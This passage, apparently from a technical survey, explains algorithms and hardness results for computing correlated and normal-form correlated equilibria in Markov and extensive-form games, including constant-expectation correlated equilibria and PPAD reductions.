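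The algorithm again uses optimistic mirror descent at each state, but the weights in the proof are now probabilities of whole histories. At step h, these weights change only when players change their strategies at earlier steps. The algorithm therefore uses smaller step sizes earlier in the game:

η_h = η₀ · T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

With H = 2 and T = 10⁷, the learners at step 1 use a step size of 0.0001·η₀ and those at step 2 use 0.1·η₀. The step-2 learners can then adapt while the probabilities of reaching them stay almost constant. The learners at step 1 contribute regret of order 1/η₁ = T^(4/7). At step 2, the changes in the weights contribute regret of order Tη₁/η₂, which is also T^(4/7). Dividing by T gives the rate T^(−3/7) in the table. Each additional step needs another, slower time scale, so the number of episodes grows exponentially with H. This is consistent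 with the theorems of Foster and colleagues, whose hard games have many steps.

In a discounted game, the players can again stop after about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps. For a fixed γ, the required number of episodes is roughly 1/ε raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. With γ = 1/2 and ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 5 steps and about 2 × 10⁵ episodes, and an accuracy of 0.01 requires 10 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰ episodes.

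Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a version for players who observe only their own states, actions and losses. It requires that every state remain reachable when all players play each action with at least a small probability. This assumption is weaker than that of Erez and colleagues. The combination lock satisfies it, though the probability of reaching the lock's last states is exponentially small.

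There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for finding a sparse CCE in discounted games. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove this under the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, the assumption that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. For every fixed rational γ between 0 and 1 and every polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, there is an inverse-polynomial accuracy at which no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE. They need this stronger assumption because, if the problem were PPAD-hard, their own algorithm could be used to solve every PPAD problem in quasi-polynomial time. The result again does not apply to V-learning, whose output can mix exponentially many product policies.

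## When players see their whole policy in advance

A mediator who hands out complete policies before the episode needs an NFCE, which is stronger than the CE that V-learning finds. In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for computing an NFCE in finite-horizon Markov games with a fixed number of players. The algorithm uses backward induction, but with a special kind of CE at each state.

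### What ordinary backward induction computes

Brown (2021), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, used backward induction to compute an equilibrium in which the recommendations at different states and steps are independent. Brown calls it an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, because players see each recommendation on reaching the state. In the terms used here it is a CE, which is weaker than an NFCE. (Brown's "normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium" is a kind of CCE, which is weaker still.)

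Brown's central version can sample any state. It runs learners with low swap regret at the last step, records their average payoffs as values, then moves back a step and repeats. The whole procedure takes polynomial time. In the decentralised version, the players can only play episodes. They fix the value of a state once they have visited it often enough, but each new value at a later step changes the payoffs at earlier steps, so they discard the values at those earlier steps and start again. The number of restarts can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. With S states, the bound is (S + 1)^H + 1 rounds of data collection, or about 10²⁰ for 100 states and ten steps. V-learning, published later the same year, does not have this exponential growth.

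Brown also strengthened the case against seeking low regret when opponents are arbitrary. The earlier parity example needs many steps, but Brown proved that the problem is NP-hard with only three steps if both rewards and transitions can change between episodes.

### Recommendations that are all worth the same

In the stop-or-enter game, backward induction failed to find an NFCE because reading the policy early revealed what the next state was worth. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore use a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, a notion that Sylvain Sorin studied in 1998 under another name. It is a CE in which obeying has the same expected payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. For each player i there is a number v_i such that

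E[ u_i(a, o) | a ] = v_i for every action a that the mediator ever recommends to player i.

The coin toss in that game fails this test, because player 1 expects a payoff of 2 after hearing "Bach" and 1 after hearing "Stravinsky". If both recommendations were worth the same to player 1, seeing one early would give player 1 no reason to change the decision to stop or enter.

Every Nash equilibrium passes the test, because all the actions a player uses are equally good responses to the other players. Some correlated distributions pass it too. In "Bach or Stravinsky", let the mediator choose with equal probability among (Bach, Bach), (Bach, Stravinsky) and (Stravinsky, Stravinsky), with player 1's action listed first. If player 1 hears "Bach", player 2 is equally likely to play either action, so obeying earns 2 half the time, an average of 1. If player 1 hears "Stravinsky", player 2 will certainly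 play it too, and obeying earns 1. Both recommendations are therefore worth 1 to player 1 and, by symmetry, to player 2. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each player only 2/3.

The extra condition can lower a player's payoff. The fair coin gives each player 3/2 on average, but in every constant-expectation CE of this game at least one player earns at most 1.

A single linear program cannot find these equilibria because they do not form a convex set. "Always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" are both constant-expectation CEs, but tossing a coin to choose between them is not. Once the numbers v_i are fixed, however, all the conditions are linear in the joint action probabilities.

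### The algorithm

Scale the rewards so that each lies between 0 and 1/H, which keeps a player's total reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm stores a value ℓ_{i,h}(s) for each player, step and state, with zeros after the last step. It works from h = H back to h = 1, and does the following at each state s:

1. For every joint action a, compute each player's payoff g_i(a) = r_{i,h}(s, a) + E[ ℓ_{i,h+1}(s′) ].
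2. List the multiples of η = ε/H between 0 and 1. A candidate assigns one of these numbers, ℓ_i, to each player.
3. For each candidate, use a linear program to look for an exact CE of the game with payoffs g_i in which every recommendation to player i is worth between ℓ_i and ℓ_i + η.
4. Stop at the first candidate for which a solution exists. Store its values, and store the solution as the distribution μ_{h,s}.

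At least one candidate must work because the game with payoffs g_i has a Nash equilibrium, and rounding its payoffs down to multiples of η gives a suitable candidate. The algorithm never has to find this equilibrium.

In the stop-or-enter game with unscaled payoffs, the candidate (2, 1) leads to "always Bach", so player 1 should enter. The candidate (1, 1) leads to the three-cell distribution above, so player 1 should stop and take 5/4. The candidate (3/2, 3/2) has no solution if η is small. The equilibrium the algorithm returns therefore depends on the order of the search.

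To use the result, the mediator independently draws one joint action from μ_{h,s} for every state and step. Each player receives their own part of every draw, and these parts together form a complete Markov policy.

### Why the draws must be independent

Suppose player i has read their whole policy and is considering a deviation. At state s and step h, the policy recommends some action b. Because the draws are independent, only b says anything about what the others will do there. Their actions have the distribution

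μ_{h,s}(b, o) / Σ_{o′} μ_{h,s}(b, o′),

whatever the policy recommends elsewhere. The history doesn't help either, since the actions the player has seen came from draws for earlier steps. Each action the player could take at s therefore has a fixed expected reward and fixed transition probabilities.

The deviating player thus faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where using the history brings no extra gain.

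This process still depends on which policy the player received, because different recommendations imply different behaviour by the others. The constant-expectation condition keeps the values nearly the same in all these cases. For every policy that player i might receive, backward induction proves two bounds at each state:

- Obeying from step h onward earns at least ℓ_{i,h}(s).
- No deviation from step h onward earns more than ℓ_{i,h}(s) + (H − h + 1)η.

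Both claims hold after the last step because all values there are zero. If they hold at step h + 1, a player who obeys at step h earns at least the expected value of g_i given the recommendation. The linear program's constraints ensure that this expected value is at least ℓ_{i,h}(s).

A player who deviates can gain up to (H − h)η more at later steps than the stored values allow for. At step h, the recommended action maximizes expected g_i because μ_{h,s} is an exact CE, and this action is worth at most ℓ_{i,h}(s) + η. Adding (H − h)η to that limit gives the second bound.

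At the first step the bounds differ by Hη = ε, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Because the argument applies to each possible policy separately, it proves the stricter version of an approximate NFCE described earlier.

### Two players and many players

The running time is

S · (AH/ε)^O(m),

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the game. As before, m is the number of players, but S here counts a state once for every step at which it can occur. For two players, or any other fixed number, this is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. The best earlier methods for NFCE were the swap-regret algorithms from 2024, which have 1/ε in the exponent.

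The table shows the work at a single state in a game with ten actions per player and ten steps, for an accuracy of 1% of the largest possible total reward. With these settings, η is 0.001 and each player has about a thousand possible values.

| Players | Candidates | Unknowns in each linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

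Solving a million small linear programs per state is slow but possible. With five players, the method is already impractical. Halving ε multiplies the number of candidates by 4 for two players and by 1,024 for ten.

Unlike V-learning, the algorithm also needs to know all the rewards and transition probabilities, and a central computer has to solve the whole game. Anagnostides and colleagues leave for future work a decentralised version that learns from play. If there are few players and a simulator is available, one could first estimate the game and then solve the estimated game. If the estimates of every reward and transition are accurate, any policy has nearly the same value in the estimated game as in the real one, so the solution would still be an approximate NFCE of the real game.

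### Hardness with independent recommendations

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that computing a constant-expectation CE is PPAD-hard when there are many players. They use polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games with a few neighbours. Suppose each player has actions 0 and 1, and let d be the amount by which action 1 beats action 0, given what the neighbours do. In simplified form, the proof replaces the payoffs with

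1/2 + d/4 for action 0, and 1/2 + d/2 for action 1.

Action 1 is still better exactly when d is positive. A player who obeys a recommendation of 0 must expect d to be at most zero, and so expects a payoff of at most 1/2. A player who obeys a recommendation of 1 must expect d to be at least zero, and so expects a payoff of at least 1/2. If both recommendations have the same expected payoff, it must be exactly 1/2, so d is zero on average after either one and the player is indifferent between the actions. In a polymatrix game, the average of d depends only on how often each neighbour plays each action, so these frequencies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The argument still holds with small constant errors.

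For two players, computing a constant-expectation CE is PPAD-hard only when the required accuracy is exponentially fine. At coarser accuracy, the grid search is efficient.

To transfer these results to NFCEs, the proof adds a player called the tester, who checks whether recommendations are worth the same. At the first step, chance selects one of the other players, who plays heads or tails against the tester. The selected player earns 2 if the coins match, and the tester earns 2 if they differ. The game ends if the selected player chose tails. Otherwise, everyone except the tester plays the original one-shot game.

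For example, suppose the one-shot game is "Bach or Stravinsky" with its payoffs halved, and a fair coin chooses the concert. A player's recommendation is then worth 1 or 1/2, and 3/4 on average. Suppose also that the tester plays heads with probability 5/16. Heads earns the selected player 10/16 + 3/4 = 1.375 on average, and tails earns 22/16 = 1.375, so a player who knows only the average is indifferent. But a player who has read the whole policy can play heads when the concert is worth 1, earning 1.625, and tails when it is worth 1/2, earning 1.375. This averages 1.5, a gain of 0.125. In this construction, an NFCE with independent recommendations must therefore use a constant-expectation CE in the one-shot game.

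Computing such an NFCE is PPAD-hard with only two steps, in two cases:

- The number of players is part of the input, each has at most two actions per state, short formulas describe the payoffs, and the accuracy is of order 1/m.
- There are three players and a constant number of states, and the accuracy is exponentially fine.

The first result makes it unlikely that any algorithm of this kind can handle many players efficiently. The second makes it unlikely that the dependence on 1/ε can be improved to log(1/ε) for three or more players.

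### Correlating the states

Both results require the mediator to draw recommendations independently across states, though recommendations to different players at the same state may still be correlated. The definition of an NFCE does not require this independence, and without it the tester can fail.

In the example, the mediator can recommend the profitable deviation itself. It tosses the coin for the concert first, then tells the selected player to choose heads if the concert is their favourite and tails otherwise. The tester still independently plays heads with probability 5/16. A player told "heads" earns 1.625 by obeying and 1.375 by switching, while a player told "tails" earns 1.375 by obeying and 1.125 by switching. The tester sees heads half the time and cannot gain by deviating either. These policies therefore form an NFCE, even though the recommendations in the one-shot game do not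 all have the same value.

The set of all NFCEs is also convex, because tossing a coin to choose between two of them gives another. The result is usually not independent across states, even if both original equilibria are. An algorithm that allowed correlation across states would therefore have a larger and simpler set to search, and might work for many players. But it would need a new proof, because a player's recommendations in other states could reveal what the other players will do, and a deviating player would no longer face an ordinary Markov decision process. Nobody has found such an algorithm or shown that none exists.

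### Extensive-form games

In a Markov game everyone sees the current state, so the algorithm can solve the rest of the game from each state separately. This is not possible in extensive-form games with hidden information. In poker, the right way to play a late betting round depends on which hands the opponents would have kept until then, and therefore on how everyone played earlier. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that this is why their method does not carry over to these games. It is an open question whether an NFCE of an extensive-form game can be computed in time polynomial in 1/ε, even for two players. Regret minimisation is unlikely to settle the question, because the lower bound on swap regret that Anagnostides and colleagues proved holds in these games.

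The hardness result for polytope games comes close to extensive-form games but does not cover them. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues first proved it in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026), for algorithms that list every strategy profile in the equilibrium. The NFCE algorithm for Markov games avoids such lists. If its equilibrium randomises between two joint actions at each of 20 states, it mixes about a million policy profiles but needs only 20 small tables to describe them. However, a compact output alone would not escape the hardness result for polytope games, because with randomised reductions the result extends to programs that sample from very long lists, provided the accuracy is correspondingly finer.

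In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, gave an upper bound on the difficulty. For any number of players who never forget what they knew or did, computing an exact NFCE is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. They worked out the results interactively with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The method has three steps:

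1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a problem in PPAD. Since the players randomise independently, it is also an approximate NFCE.
2. Shorten the list of strategy profiles without changing what any player could gain from any deviation.
3. Keep the shortened list, and use a linear program to find new probabilities that make the equilibrium exact.

The third step works because the smallest achievable gap on a short list is either zero or above a known threshold. So if the approximate equilibrium's gap is below the threshold, an exact solution exists on the same list.

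The shortened list has at most 1 + Σ_i d_i(d_i + 1) profiles, where d_i is the sum, over all of player i's decisions, of the number of available actions minus one. If two players each face 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 10¹² pairs of complete plans, but 841 pairs are enough for an exact NFCE.

Cheval and colleagues also proved a corresponding hardness result for two players, but only if the list is limited to (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) profiles. In their construction, a public coin decides whether the players play a hard one-shot game with r actions each or a matching game with m labels (m is not the number of players here). Player 1 wants the labels to match, and player 2 wants them to differ. In any NFCE, the opponent's labels must therefore all be equally likely even after a player sees their own whole plan, and this alone requires at least m² profiles.

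For r = 10, the proof uses m = 8,192. The limit is then 8,201² profiles, only 0.2% more than m². A limit this close to m² forces the players' actions in the hard game to be nearly independent, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

This proof depends on the limit on the list's length. If the list could be r² = 100 times as long, one could compute an exact NFCE of the whole game in polynomial time by using linear programming to find an ordinary CE of the one-shot game and combining it with independent, uniformly random labels. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard with longer lists or with no limit.
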